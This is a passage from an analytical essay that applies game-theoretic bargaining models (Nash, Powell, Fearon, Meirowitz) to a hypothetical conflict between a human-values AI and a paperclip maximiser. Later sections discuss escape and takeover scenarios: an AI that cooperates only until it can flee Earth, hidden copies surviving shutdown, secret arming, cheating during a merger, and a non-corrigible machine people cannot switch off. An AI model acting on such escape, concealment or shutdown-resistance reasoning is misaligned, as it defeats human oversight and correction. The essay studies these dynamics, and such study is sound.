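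Baliga and Sjöström describe a model, based on earlier work by Vincent Crawford and others, in which rational agents foresee this and still take the risk. Each side decides whether to attempt a commitment, which succeeds with probability q. If neither succeeds, the existing division stands. If only one succeeds, the other gives in. If both succeed, there is a war, so when both sides make the attempt, they fight with probability q².

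Suppose q is one half and the existing division is Nash's, with 74 units for people and 26 for paperclips. The table shows what the human-values agent can expect, not counting any losses from the attempt itself.

| | The maximiser attempts a commitment | The maximiser holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The human-values agent attempts one | 71.5 | 79 |
| The human-values agent holds back | 69 | 74 |

The AI does better by attempting a commitment, whatever the maximiser does, as long as the attempt uses up less than 2.5 units. The maximiser would gain just as much, so it attempts one too. Both then face a 25% chance of war, and each expects 2.5 units less than if neither had tried. They run this risk even though neither side has private information or has misjudged the odds. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the two sides can't agree in advance to avoid these tactics, because the tactics are part of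 the bargaining itself.

One example is the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s, where France and Britain sent expeditions and built forts to establish their claims. According to one historian, neither government wanted to fight. Local commanders clashed in ways nobody had foreseen, and by then neither side could back down.

Making war more destructive can make it more likely, as Baliga and Sjöström find in a version of the model where each side privately knows how much it would lose by trying to commit itself. A side that has not committed itself will concede more to avoid a worse war, so the other side gains more from a successful commitment. A maximiser's button could make war more likely in this way, by increasing what the maximiser hopes to gain from a firm demand.

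A shared rule would help, because agents that both expect Nash's division have no reason to make incompatible demands. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950), an earlier version of Nash's paper on threats, derives the solution both from general conditions and from a model of the negotiation. Binding promises leave many outcomes stable, so Kalai and Kalai think it useful for theory to pick one. But each agent may prefer the rule that favours it. With the button wired up, the ROSE value would give the human-values agent 85 units, and Nash's method would give the maximiser 30. If each agent commits to its preferred rule, their demands add up to 115 units and they fight.

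Accepting an excessive demand only some of the time can soften such disagreements. Suppose there is no button, and the human-values agent thinks 10 units is fair but the maximiser demands 15. If the agent accepts with a probability slightly below two thirds and otherwise fights, the maximiser expects slightly less than 10 units, so it gains nothing by asking for more than 10. The human-values agent expects about 83 units, compared with 85 from always giving in and 80 from always fighting. If the maximiser has the button and demands 30, the same policy means accepting slightly less than a third of the time. The human-values agent then expects only about 50 units, 20 fewer than it would keep by giving in.

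## Counting the cost of arming

A rule for dividing resources also affects what the two agents do before they negotiate. If the human-values agent concedes more when the maximiser is harder to shut down, the maximiser has a reason to build defences or weapons. The questioner in 2017 feared that this would start an arms race, which might end in war before either side found it worth negotiating.

If the human-values agent is certain to win a war and the two agents split the saving from peace, Y, evenly, the maximiser gets half of Y. If the maximiser raises Y from 20 to 40 units by arming, its share rises from 10 to 20, so it gains from arming whenever that uses fewer than 10 units. The human-values agent then keeps 80 units instead of 90, even though no war takes place.

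If the human-values agent either concedes half the stock or fights, a maximiser that would take 49 units to shut down gets nothing, while one that would take 51 gets 50 units. The maximiser would therefore use almost any amount of resources to get past the threshold. Evenly dividing Y, the units saved by not fighting, weakens this incentive but doesn't end it at any particular level of Y. Each extra unit of Y gains the maximiser half a unit, whether Y is 20 or 70, so it stops only when the next one would take more than half a unit to add. If the first defences take few resources and later ones take many, it might use 5 units to bring Y to 40 and then stop, leaving 15 of the 20 units it receives for paperclips.

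Weapons that could win the war are worth more than defences that only make it more destructive. Under Nash's rule, a 20% chance of winning raises the maximiser's share from 10 units to 26, so it would spend up to 16 units on weapons to get that chance. Extra destruction is worth less to a stronger maximiser. If it already has a 20% chance, doubling the destruction from 20 units to 40 raises its share only from 26 to 32. If the two sides are equally strong, extra destruction doesn't change their shares, because both expect to lose the same amount.

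The human-values agent can arm too. In the next table, its chance of winning starts at 80%, and either side can spend 6 units to raise its own chance by 10 percentage points. Under Nash's rule, that increase moves 8 units to the side that arms. Each cell lists the human-values agent's final holding first.

| | The maximiser arms | The maximiser holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The human-values agent arms | 68 and 20 | 76 and 18 |
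| The human-values agent holds back | 66 and 28 | 74 and 26 |

Each side does better by arming, whatever the other does. But when both arm, the odds are the same as if neither had, and each side has 6 fewer units.

For an AI, arming may also mean rewriting itself to become more capable. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Self-improvement races* warns that an AI which does this too hastily may end up with different goals, and that competition gives every AI a reason to take the risk. A human-values agent could win the race but no longer value people. In the table, it gains 2 units by arming while the maximiser holds back. A 5% risk of losing its values would reduce the expected value of its 82 units by about 4, so it would do better not to arm in this way.

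An arms race can turn into war because the human-values agent can predict how the race will develop. If the agent attacks while Y is 20, it keeps 80 units, the same as if it waits until Y is 40 and then concedes 20. If it expects Y to rise above 40, it does better to attack at once.

### Skipping the race

The participant who favoured merging replied that the maximiser would not need to build anything. The two agents would work out what each would lose in an arms race or a war, take this into account when bargaining, and merge without arming or fighting.

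In the example where the maximiser spends 5 units to raise Y to 40, the race leaves the human-values agent with 80 units and paperclips with 15. If the two agents foresee this and instead divide equally the 5 units the race would waste, the human-values agent gets 82.5 and paperclips get 17.5, so both do better than they would after a race. If the race also had a 10% chance of ending in war, avoiding it would save another 4 units on average.

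But paperclips now get 17.5 units instead of 10, even though the maximiser has built nothing. The reply avoids the waste of an arms race, but the maximiser is still rewarded for being able to run one. The size of this reward depends on what would happen if the talks failed. If the human-values agent would attack before the maximiser could build any defences, the disagreement point is a war that destroys 20 units, and an even division gives paperclips 10 again.

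The two sides have to reach a bargain early, because no agreement can recover the resources they have already put into weapons. A maximiser might fortify its power supply before it knows it has a rival. Even talks that start early can finish late, and one commenter in the 2017 thread pointed out that a weaker side may drag them out if it gains power in the meantime. When each extra unit of Y is worth half a unit of resources, a maximiser that can build during negotiations has a reason to prolong them.

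The two agents also have to agree on how the race would have gone. The human-values agent might expect Y to reach only 30, so it would concede 15 units and keep 85. The maximiser might expect to raise Y to 60 by spending 5 units, which would leave it with 25. Together they expect 110 units, so no division of 100 will satisfy both. Forecasts of an arms race are even harder to check than claims about present strength. The questioner thought such a game almost impossible to predict, and the defender of bargaining admitted that almost nothing was known about bargaining between AIs.

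Finally, the deal has to bind both sides. Once the maximiser has its 17.5 units, it could still build the defences and ask for more. The agreement must therefore include a promise not to arm, but that promise would mean little if either side could arm in secret. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* that when each side can arm in secret, there is no stable outcome in which neither ever arms, because each could gain by secretly arming and overpowering the other. They add that an outcome in which both sides arm but never fight is also unstable, because if each knew there would be no fight, it would secretly choose not to arm, to save resources. Hidden weapons cannot deter anyone, a point the paper illustrates with Dr. Strangelove's complaint about a doomsday machine that its owners kept secret.

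Visible weapons don't guarantee peace either. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models countries that choose how heavily to arm and then whether to fight. If the costs of war are neither very high nor very low, every equilibrium mixes "dove", "hawk" and "deterrent" strategies, and there is some chance of war in any given period. According to Meirowitz and colleagues, the 2009 version assumes that each side sees the other's weapons before they negotiate, so secrecy is not the cause. However, the result does not directly answer the defender of bargaining, because the countries have no chance to negotiate a way out of the arms race before they choose their weapons.

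### When peace costs more than war

Powell's finding that a satisfied state always prefers appeasing its rival to fighting comes from a model in which staying ready to fight is free. In the same article, he shows that when readiness is costly, a state may prefer to attack even if it could deter its rival indefinitely, because victory would let it stop paying for deterrence.

Imagine that the 100 units are an income that arrives every period. The human-values agent keeps 80 under an agreement, but has to spend 15 of them on deterring the maximiser, which leaves 65. It has a 90% chance of winning a war that would permanently destroy a fifth of the income. For a very patient agent, which hardly cares about the period of fighting itself, war is worth

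$$100 \times 0.9 \times (1 - 0.2) = 72$$

units a period. The agent therefore does better to attack, although it would prefer peace if deterrence cost less than 8.

The maximiser can prevent this by accepting a smaller share, but only if it doesn't have to spend too much on weapons. It has 20 units a period and can expect only 8 from war. If it spends 3 units on weapons, it can hand over another 8, leaving the human-values agent with 73 and itself with 9. Both then prefer peace. But if it has to spend 10 on weapons, it can give up no more than 2 before war becomes the better choice for it, and the human-values agent needs at least 7 to choose peace. This assumes that the transfer doesn't change what either side must spend. Together, the two sides spend 18 units on weapons in the first case and 25 in the second, compared with the 20 that war would destroy.

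Powell derives the general condition. Let m₁ and m₂ be the fractions of all resources that the two sides spend on weapons. Let g be the advantage of attacking, measured as the difference between one side's chance of winning when it rearms and attacks and its chance when the other side does so. If both sides are very patient, at least one of them prefers war when

$$d < m_1 + m_2 + (1-d)\,g.$$

If war destroys 20 units, an advantage of 10 percentage points is worth 8, so spending just over 12 units on weapons would be enough to make war attractive to one side.

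Powell's historical example is a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, written before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter a Soviet attack by staying ready to inflict greater losses in return. He worried that paying for this indefinitely would "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In those circumstances, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment they could choose.

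The United States did not start that war, so the letter is evidence that a leader took the argument seriously, but not that the argument was right. Powell's formula also omits Eisenhower's second fear. Permanent readiness for war may damage what a side is trying to protect, as well as use up its resources. This matters more to an agent that values human freedom than to a paperclip maximiser.

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) likewise lists expensive deterrence as a cause of war in its own right, even without private information or a sudden shift in power. But by the paper's figures, 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory for either side, so a state that fights to save the cost of deterrence may still face its rival afterwards.

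Turning the maximiser off would end the need for deterrence, unless it had hidden copies of itself. If the human-values agent still had to use 15 units a period for deterrence after winning, war would be worth only 90% of 65, or 58.5, and the agent would do better to keep the peace. But the damage from war might not be permanent. If the agent could rebuild everything and never needed weapons again, war would eventually yield an expected 90 units a period, 10 more than the agent keeps under the agreement even if deterrence required no resources.

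Deterrence that used fewer resources would be better than either war or a heavily armed peace. If inspections let the human-values agent spend 5 units a period on deterrence instead of 15, it would have 75, which is more than the 72 it expects from fighting.

### Settlements that encourage arming

Meirowitz and colleagues ask how the prospect of peace talks affects a state's decision to arm, whereas people usually judge talks by whether they settle existing disputes. The risk of a ruinous war is one of the things that discourage a state from arming, so an institution that reduces this risk may lead to more weapons.

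Their model has two sides that start out equally strong. Each can secretly use resources to become strong, then each demands a share, and they fight if the demands are incompatible. Suppose there are the usual 100 units to divide, war destroys 20 of them, a strong side has an 80% chance of beating a weak one, and arming uses up 9 units. In the best outcome available without talks, each side arms half the time. A strong side demands 64 units, which is what it could expect from fighting a weak one, and a weak side settles for 36. War breaks out only if both are strong, which happens 25% of the time.

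Now suppose the two sides tell each other how strong they are before making their demands, and that these talks prevent a tenth of the wars between strong sides. If each side still armed half of the time, the chance of war would fall to 22.5%. But the talks make arming safer, so both sides arm more often. Arming is the better choice whenever a strong side has less than a 50% chance of having to fight, so they arm more often until that chance is back to 50%. Each side then arms about 56% of the time, and the overall chance of war is about 28%.

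A mediator can do better by speaking to each side in confidence. When one side is strong and the other is weak, the mediator usually proposes 64 units for the strong side but occasionally proposes an even split. The strong side accepts the even split because it can't tell whether its opponent is also strong. Weak sides therefore do slightly better than they would in direct talks, and strong sides do no better than they would by fighting. This makes a weak side less tempted to claim that it is strong. It also reduces the temptation to become strong, although the mediator is only trying to settle the current dispute.

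The formulas in the paper give the following results for this example.

| | Chance that each side arms | Chance of war | Average holding of each side after paying for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% | 43.0 |
| Direct talks | 56% | 28% | 42.2 |
| Confidential mediation | 44% | 17% | 44.3 |

Meirowitz and colleagues prove that no institution could do better in their model, even one explicitly meant to discourage arming, unless it had its own information or money to pay the two sides. The mediator doesn't need the power to enforce a settlement, but must be able to quit. When both sides claim to be strong in this example, the mediator quits about 84% of the time, and war follows. Without that risk, every weak side would claim to be strong. Gianluca Esposito, an experienced mediator at the Council of Europe, told the researchers that mediators understand the importance of a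 credible threat to quit. The result still holds if there is a small chance that the mediator can't quit, or that the two sides resume negotiating afterwards.

The comparison also depends on weapons being secret and arming costs being moderate. In this example, the paper's main results cover only a narrow range of costs, from about 8.2 to 9.9 units. The model does not describe a maximiser that starts out much weaker than its rival. It is useful as evidence that a method of settling disputes can encourage arming, but less useful for predicting how much a paperclip maximiser would arm.

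There is some evidence of a similar effect in real conflicts. Meirowitz and colleagues cite Kuperman (2008), who found that expecting humanitarian military intervention had emboldened weaker groups to start conflicts with dominant ones. In *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, the same four researchers find that outside intervention makes conflict more likely when it makes war less destructive for everyone. For example, a third AI that promised to protect both sides' factories might make the human-values agent and the maximiser more willing to fight.

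### What to add to Y and to s

Y, the loss from shutdown, should include the resources that the human-values agent would use to build weapons for the attack, whatever the fighting would destroy, and any risk that the agent damages its own values in the rush to arm. The agent should estimate the destruction for the time when it plans to attack. It should therefore count defences that the maximiser might build next year if it plans to wait, but not if it plans to attack today.

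The conceded share, s, should include whatever the maximiser can demand because it is able to arm, plus the resources spent on inspections or deterrence for as long as the agreement lasts. This spending counts only if the agreement makes it necessary. An army that the agent also needs to guard against other rivals doesn't count, because the agent would maintain it even if it turned the maximiser off.

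Suppose a human-values agent is certain to win. An immediate attack would destroy 20 of its 100 units and require 5 units of weapons, and the risk to its values counts as another 3, so Y is 28. The maximiser will settle for 17.5 units. If inspections use 4 units over the whole life of the agreement, s is 21.5 and the agent should make the deal. If the maximiser refuses inspections and the agent has to use 15 units for deterrence instead, s is 32.5 and it should attack. The deal is worth making only if keeping the peace takes less than 10.5 units.

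An agent that expects to meet other rivals should also ask whether they will arm because they have seen this one gain from it. If two later rivals would each gain an extra 10 units by arming, the agent's total loss from the deal with inspections is 41.5 units, and fighting becomes the better choice. But the agent should count those 20 units only if refusing the deal would keep the later rivals from arming. Rivals that have just seen it destroy a maximiser may arm anyway, for fear of being destroyed too.

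## Making the agreement hold

Two agents that know each other's strength and agree on fair terms may still go to war if one of them would later gain by breaking the deal and the other foresees this. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

### When the balance of power is about to change

Suppose again that the 100 units arrive every period and that a war would permanently destroy a fifth of this income. The maximiser has a 20% chance of winning today, but its new factories will raise this to 50% next period. The human-values agent can expect 64 units a period from fighting now. If the human-values agent waits, the maximiser will expect 40 units a period from a war and accept no less, so the human-values agent will keep at most 60.

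Both agents would do better than in a war if the maximiser took 30 units in every period and left the human-values agent 70. The maximiser can expect only 16 from a war today. But from next period on, it could get 40 by fighting, so it would have no reason to stick to 30. The human-values agent foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage.

Powell derives the general condition. Let p be the maximiser's present chance of winning, Δ the amount by which that chance will rise, and d the fraction of the income that a war destroys. Fighting now is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) of the income to the human-values agent. Waiting leaves it with whatever remains after it has satisfied a stronger maximiser. A very patient agent therefore fights now when

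$$(1-p)(1-d) > 1-(p+\Delta)(1-d), \quad \text{or} \quad \Delta(1-d) > d.$$

The left side of the shorter version is the rise in the maximiser's war value, and the right side is the saving from peace. With d = 0.2, the limit on the rise in its strength is 25 percentage points. The maximiser's present strength doesn't affect this limit, so a rise from 10% to 40% is as dangerous as a rise from 50% to 80%. If a war destroyed half the income, no rise would be large enough to make attacking worthwhile.

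The human-values agent's patience matters because the maximiser can compensate it in advance. Before its factories start work, the maximiser can hand over its whole income, so that the agent gets 100 units for one period and 60 from then on. In this example, that prevents an attack if the agent values the next period less than 90% as much as the present one. More warning doesn't help if the maximiser's chance of winning still rises in one jump, because the agent can wait and attack just before it. The most dangerous changes are therefore both large and sudden. Suppose instead that the maximiser's chance climbs by 5 points a period for six periods, and that the agent values each period 2% less than the one before. If the agent collects all 100 units in each of the six periods before the climb is complete, and 60 from then on, peace is worth as much to it as a steady 64.6 units a period, slightly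 more than the 64 it can expect from attacking at the start.

If one state were about to build a superintelligent AI, other states might attack it for the same reason. The state could sincerely promise to share the benefits, but once it had the AI, perhaps nobody could hold it to that promise.

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) provides some evidence that this mechanism works on people. It uses laboratory experiments to separate the effects of commitment problems from those of private information, which are hard to tell apart in historical wars. The commitment problem sharply increased the frequency of conflict. When power was going to shift, adding private information made no significant difference. Quek then checked the result against Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War. The comparison applies only to situations where power is already shifting, so it doesn't show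 that private information is harmless. People in a laboratory may also be more impatient or more vengeful than the agents in Powell's model. Still, the results suggest that the human-values agent should worry about future shifts in power even if it knows the current balance exactly.

### Conceding something that makes the rival stronger

The concession itself can shift the balance. If the human-values agent gives up a power station, the maximiser may be better placed to demand the next one. Powell describes Fearon's surprising result that the two sides never fight as long as each small concession changes the odds only slightly, even though fighting at the start could spare the agent a long series of demands. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, each time just enough to leave the other side indifferent between giving way and going to war.

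The result changes if one concession sharply alters the chance of winning, as giving up a mountain pass or a river crossing might. Powell shows that when war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the chance of winning must jump by at least d/(1 − d) to ensure a war. With d = 0.2, this is again 25 percentage points. He thinks jumps this large are less plausible between states than small ones. Large jumps may be more plausible between AIs, since a single computing centre could hold most of an agent's ability to plan.

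The human-values agent should therefore consider what it concedes as well as how much. Giving away 20 units of remote asteroids may be safer than giving away 5 units of chip factories, even though the maximiser would make more paperclips from the asteroids.

### The advantage of striking first

A first-strike advantage can prevent a lasting agreement even if neither side is growing. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20 and leave the rest to the winner. The human-values agent has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first, but only a 45% chance if the maximiser does. Attacking first is then worth 60 units on average to the human-values agent and 44 to the maximiser. They would need at least 104 units between them to give up attacking, so no division of the 100 units can satisfy both.

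In Powell's notation, a side wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if the other side does, so the advantage of going first is 2f. No division satisfies both when

$$2f(1-d) > d.$$

This is the earlier condition with 2f in place of Δ. The two cases match because an agent that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, which has the same effect as letting the rival grow stronger. A smaller first-strike advantage leaves a little room for a deal. If striking first gave the human-values agent a 70% chance of winning and the maximiser a 50% chance, attacking would be worth 56 units to the human-values agent and 40 to the maximiser, so the bargaining range would shrink from 20 units to 4.

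Backup power supplies and widely scattered copies can help an agreement hold, because they make a surprise attack less decisive. If both agents protect themselves this way, each has less to fear from negotiating and more deals become workable, even though the precautions may look like preparation for war.

### A side that is not united

Powell adds a case in which the shift happens within one of the two sides. Suppose two groups of people share control of the human-values agent. Whichever group is in charge keeps 80% of what the agent gets and passes 20% to the other. If the agent makes peace, the group now in charge has a 50% chance of staying in charge, while winning a war would raise that chance to 90%.

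Even if the maximiser accepts its minimum of 16 units, peace leaves the agent 84, of which the group in charge can expect 42. War is worth 64 units to the agent, and the group in charge can expect about 47 of them. That group therefore prefers war, although the agent as a whole loses 20 units. The other group would be willing to offer compensation for peace, but it could break that promise once it took over. A paperclip maximiser has no such factions, so it may be a more dependable partner in this respect than an agent that answers to people.

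### Playing for time

An agent that is growing stronger can gain from its growth by delaying an agreement, without having to break one. Under Nash's rule, each percentage point the maximiser adds to its chance of winning moves 0.8 units into its share. If its chance rises by 2 points a week, ten weeks of argument over the wording of a treaty will gain it 16 units.

The human-values agent could set a deadline and threaten to attack when it expires. The maximiser will believe the threat only if attacking would then be better for the agent than continuing the talks. It may not be better if the maximiser is gaining strength slowly and war would be destructive. The agent could instead ask the maximiser to agree, on the first day, that the terms will reflect their strengths on that day. But the maximiser will want to break this promise too once it is stronger.

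The side making the offers can also gain from delay. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) examines a model in which this side can answer a rejection with a new offer instead of going to war. Postponing the war weakens the other side's bargaining position, because its alternative to a deal is now further away. The advantage disappears as the two sides become very patient.

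Fey and colleagues also test an old warning against making concessions, which Thucydides attributes to Pericles: "If you give in, you will immediately be confronted with some greater demand". The reasoning is that accepting an offer reveals weakness. In the model, one side doesn't know how much the other would lose in a war. It makes an offer and may withdraw it after the other side accepts. In equilibrium it never does, even though it has just learned from the acceptance that its opponent is the weaker type.

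The low offer of 4 units in the earlier example shows why. When the rival accepts, the human-values agent learns that it is weak, but a weak rival would not have taken less than 4 units anyway. The result is reassuring about demands prompted by new knowledge, but it does not cover demands made after one side grows stronger, because Fey and colleagues keep the balance of power fixed.

### Cooperation until escape

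With a share of 26 units, the maximiser gains more by keeping the agreement than by going to war, as long as it expects war to yield less than 26. If war still destroys 20 of the 100 units, this holds while its chance of winning is below 32.5%. Its chance was 20% when it signed, so the agreement can survive a modest shift in the balance of power, but it would fail if the maximiser moved somewhere the human-values agent can't reach.

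Reay examines this possibility in *Defect or Cooperate*, part of a series on designing safe AI systems. His paperclip maximiser, Clippy, is one of ten roughly equally powerful AIs loose on the internet, and it controls a tenth of their computers. It values paperclips by how long they exist, counting earlier years very slightly more than later ones. Turning the Earth's crust into paperclips would be worth at most about 10<sup>20</sup> of these weighted paperclip years, the solar system about 10<sup>30</sup>, and the Milky Way about 10<sup>40</sup>.

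Clippy can either try to seize everything or settle for a tenth. Let F be its chance of succeeding if it tries, and G the chance that it gets its tenth if it cooperates, which depends on no other AI carrying out a successful grab. Cooperation is better when

$$0.1\,G > F.$$

If the other AIs have a 99% chance of stopping anyone who defects, F is 0.01 and G is about 0.99, so Clippy cooperates. At 90%, F is 0.1 and G is 0.9, and defecting is just worthwhile for Clippy. The break-even point is about 91%. At 50%, every AI whose goals allow it will defect at once.

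Reay concludes that even a maximiser with no interest in human survival may cooperate until it is sure of escaping the Earth's gravity. He compares the maximiser to a banker who could earn more by breaking the rules on risk but would lose every past bonus if his employer found out. If the employer watches closely enough, the banker follows the rules until he retires, after which nobody can fine him.

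One reader doubted that the threat was realistic, because nobody knows clearly how to kill an AI of this kind. There is also little room for error. Even having nine out of ten AIs on the right side is not enough if they catch a defector only 90% of the time, and the human-values agent in the paperclip problem has no allies.

In Powell's terms, the launch of the first spacecraft is a sudden and enormous shift in power. Before the launch, the human-values agent should therefore collect anything the maximiser owes it, or make sure it can still enforce the deal afterwards. If it can do neither, it may have to fight while the maximiser is still on the ground.

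Reay also mentions that the other AIs could offer to spare Clippy if it let them add a rule to its values against harming humanity. Clippy might accept if it expected to make more paperclips that way than by fighting. Once changed, it would not want to break the agreement later. Merging the agents goes further, since neither original agent survives to break the agreement.

### Merging

The participant who defended peace in the 2017 thread suggested the following procedure:

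1. The two agents bargain over the design of a joint AI.
2. They build it in a place that both can watch.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. They shut themselves down, and the new AI pursues their combined goals.

If this works, the shift in power that caused the earlier war no longer matters, because there is no separate maximiser to grow strong and ask for 40 units. The joint AI can devote 30 units a period to paperclips for ever.

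In *trade or merge?*, a mailing list message, Dai (2008) compared two AIs to two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with each other's secrets. Merging avoids some of this, but the merged company has to monitor employees who have their own aims. A merged AI would not have that problem, because the two AIs would build it with aims they had agreed on. Dai also argued that checking a new AI during its construction is much easier than proving what code an existing one is running. The maximiser might show its rival a harmless program while running a different one, but this would be harder with a machine that both had watched being built from the start.

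Each step still gives a dishonest agent a chance to cheat. While the agents bargain over the new AI's design, the maximiser could propose one with a subtle flaw that only it understands, such as a rule that leads the AI to neglect people after a thousand years. The human-values agent can insist on a design simple enough to check, though a simple design may be less capable. Agents that merge must also still agree on their shares, because Dai's aim in a later discussion was to remove the need for courts, not for bargaining.

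To build an AI jointly, both agents must watch everything that goes into it, including the parts and the tools used to make them. Tampering with a chip could do as much harm as tampering with the program. The building site is also a tempting target, because whoever seizes the half-finished AI might be able to complete it alone.

An agent might hold something back during the transfer. If each agent hands over a small part of its resources at a time, a cheat can gain at most about one instalment by stopping. The agents should hand over resources in proportion to what they hold, so that the odds between them stay the same, and no single instalment should be large enough to change those odds by anywhere near 25 percentage points. This is harder with things that can't be split, such as a missile base or a legal right.

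As a further safeguard, Dai suggested programming the joint AI to act exactly like the human-values agent if the maximiser failed to transfer its resources, and exactly like the maximiser if the human-values agent failed to. Neither agent would then lose by transferring first, because its resources would still serve its own goal if the other cheated. However, the joint AI must be able to tell whether each agent has transferred everything. A maximiser with a hidden factory could claim to have done so, and perhaps accuse its rival of cheating.

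One commenter in 2017 pointed out that a simultaneous shutdown is vulnerable to defection, since each side may wait for the other to go first. This matters less if the transfers have gone well, because the joint AI then holds nearly everything and can turn both originals off itself. The remaining risk is a secret copy of the maximiser, which would start with very little but could begin the problem again.

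The same commenter had found from some business experience that almost every deal includes some cheating, "and the cheating is everytime something new". The reply was that an AI could devise a much more secure procedure than people could. Both claims may be true, but an AI could equally devise much better ways to cheat.

The human-values agent doesn't need to be certain that the maximiser will honour the agreement. Suppose a completed merger is worth 74 units to the agent, a war is worth 64, and being tricked by the maximiser would leave it with nothing. Merging is better than war if the chance that the maximiser completes the merger honestly is above about 86%. If safeguards ensure that the agent keeps 40 units even when tricked, the required chance falls to about 71%. Limiting the damage from cheating can therefore be as useful as making cheating less likely.

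Dai suggested that two minds that can't merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal. Someone, such as a trusted third party, would have to check that both had done it. If every mind joins one group or another this way, the process may stop when two groups are left, because no third party remains to check them.

### Combining two goals

The usual proposal is to give the joint AI a weighted sum of the original utility functions. If the human-values agent's utility function is U<sub>H</sub>, the maximiser's is U<sub>P</sub>, and w is a weight between 0 and 1, the joint AI maximises

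$$U = w\,U_H + (1-w)\,U_P.$$

A theorem Harsanyi proved in 1955 supports this choice. Suppose both original agents and the joint AI maximise expected value using the same probabilities, and the joint AI agrees with the originals whenever they agree with each other. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. With any other utility function, it would sometimes choose something that both originals would have rejected.

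The sum causes trouble when both agents value resources linearly. If w is slightly above one half, each unit adds more to the sum when it goes to people, so the joint AI gives all 100 units to people. If w is slightly below one half, it uses all 100 for paperclips. At exactly one half, every division gives the same sum, so the AI has no reason to choose the split of 74 and 26 units it would choose under Nash's rule.

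*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes an even harder case, in which one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets 1 point if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and nothing otherwise. They can't both succeed, and an equal split satisfies neither. If they merged into one AI that gave both goals equal weight, it would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if only slightly. The AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge unless the merger gave it close to a 50% chance. The merged AI could offer that by tossing a coin to choose the goal, but an agent that maximises expected value never strictly prefers a coin toss between two options to the better of the two, whatever weights it uses. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be able to merge only into one that was irrational by the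 usual definition.

A later suggestion avoids this by drawing the weights at random. The agents bargain over the odds, and the draw determines the joint AI's goal. In the staples case, the AI is equally likely to want only paperclips or only staples. In the running example, it has a 74% chance of caring only about people and a 26% chance of caring only about paperclips. Whatever the outcome, the AI is rational in the ordinary sense.

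If the draw takes place while the original agents still hold their resources, the loser will want to fight. Both agents therefore have to hand everything over to the joint AI before it makes the draw, and it has to use a source of randomness that neither could have rigged.

A risk-averse agent doesn't need a lottery over the whole future, which would suit it badly. Suppose the human-values agent's utility is the square root of its resources, while the maximiser's utility rises linearly with its own. Nash's rule gave paperclips about 33 units in this case. A joint AI will choose the same division without a lottery if it counts one point of the human-values agent's utility as equal to about 16.4 units given to paperclips.

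Fixed weights can still produce bad surprises. Suppose that this joint AI later discovers how to make twice as many paperclips from each unit of metal. Paperclips are now a better use of resources by its combined measure, so it cuts people's share from 67 units to about 17. The human-values agent would regret the merger, but it no longer exists to object. To prevent this, the original agents could make the weights depend on later discoveries, or tell the joint AI to keep to fixed shares of resources, whatever those resources later produce.

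Differences in belief can also block a merger. In Dai's second example, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each try uses up a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2 points, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 points from trying its own. A joint AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 points from either, and leave the safe alone. Both originals would foresee this and refuse to merge. They could still agree to let the joint AI try both combinations, but that agreement would have to list particular actions, making it more like a contract than a shared goal.

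### Whether there is anything to combine

The agents can agree on how to weight paperclips against human happiness even if the two have no common scale. They settle the weights by bargaining, which, as with Nash's rule, requires no moral comparison between the two goals.

According to *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, it seems increasingly plausible that AIs will not have explicit utility functions. If they don't, proposing to merge their utility functions is not much better than proposing to merge those of two people. Reading each other's source code may not help much either, and the post compares it to two people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans.

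Defenders of merging have replied that AIs may write down their goals explicitly as they improve themselves, because this protects them against manipulation and gradual changes in what they want. Even without explicit goals, two AIs could negotiate compromise values and jointly build a successor that holds them. If each AI contained a neural network that scored outcomes, they could train the successor on a weighted average of the two scores. They would probably still have to inspect the networks to agree on the weighting, since either AI might have exaggerated its scores.

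Developers' current methods for merging AI models, which combine the models' weights, are poor evidence that the paperclip merger would work. These methods don't reliably turn two agents with different goals into one that pursues a compromise between them.

The objection applies more strongly to the human half of the merger. A paperclip maximiser's goal is simple enough for the joint AI to copy exactly, but nobody has a comparable formula for what humans value. If the joint AI receives an exact account of paperclips and an approximate account of human values, all the errors will be on the human side. A human-values agent that agrees to a 74% share should estimate how much of it would go to things that people really want. If errors would waste a tenth of that share, the merger is worth about 67 units to the agent, only slightly more than the 64 it can expect from war.

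### An AI that people can switch off

People could correct such errors later if the joint AI were *corrigible*, meaning that it let people shut it down or change how it works. But in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that a corrigible AI seems unable to merge with one that isn't corrigible, or isn't corrigible in the same way. The maximiser has no reason to put its resources into a machine that people could later change to make no paperclips.

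A small risk that people will later take back the whole paperclip share need not prevent an agreement with a maximiser that only counts expected paperclips. If the risk were 20%, a promise of 32.5 units would be worth the same to the maximiser as a guaranteed 26. A human-values agent with linear value would lose nothing on average by making the larger promise, since it would sometimes get everything back. But the maximiser has good reason to think that the risk is much higher than 20%. The people in control would gain 32.5 units by breaking the agreement, and they may feel no obligation to a machine that would turn their planet into paperclips.

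The people could give up the power to change the paperclip share and keep the power to change everything else. This would work if they could edit one of the joint AI's two goals without changing the other. Shutting down the joint AI would still stop paperclip production, so the agreement would have to specify what would make the paperclips afterwards, perhaps a simpler machine that people had no power to turn off.

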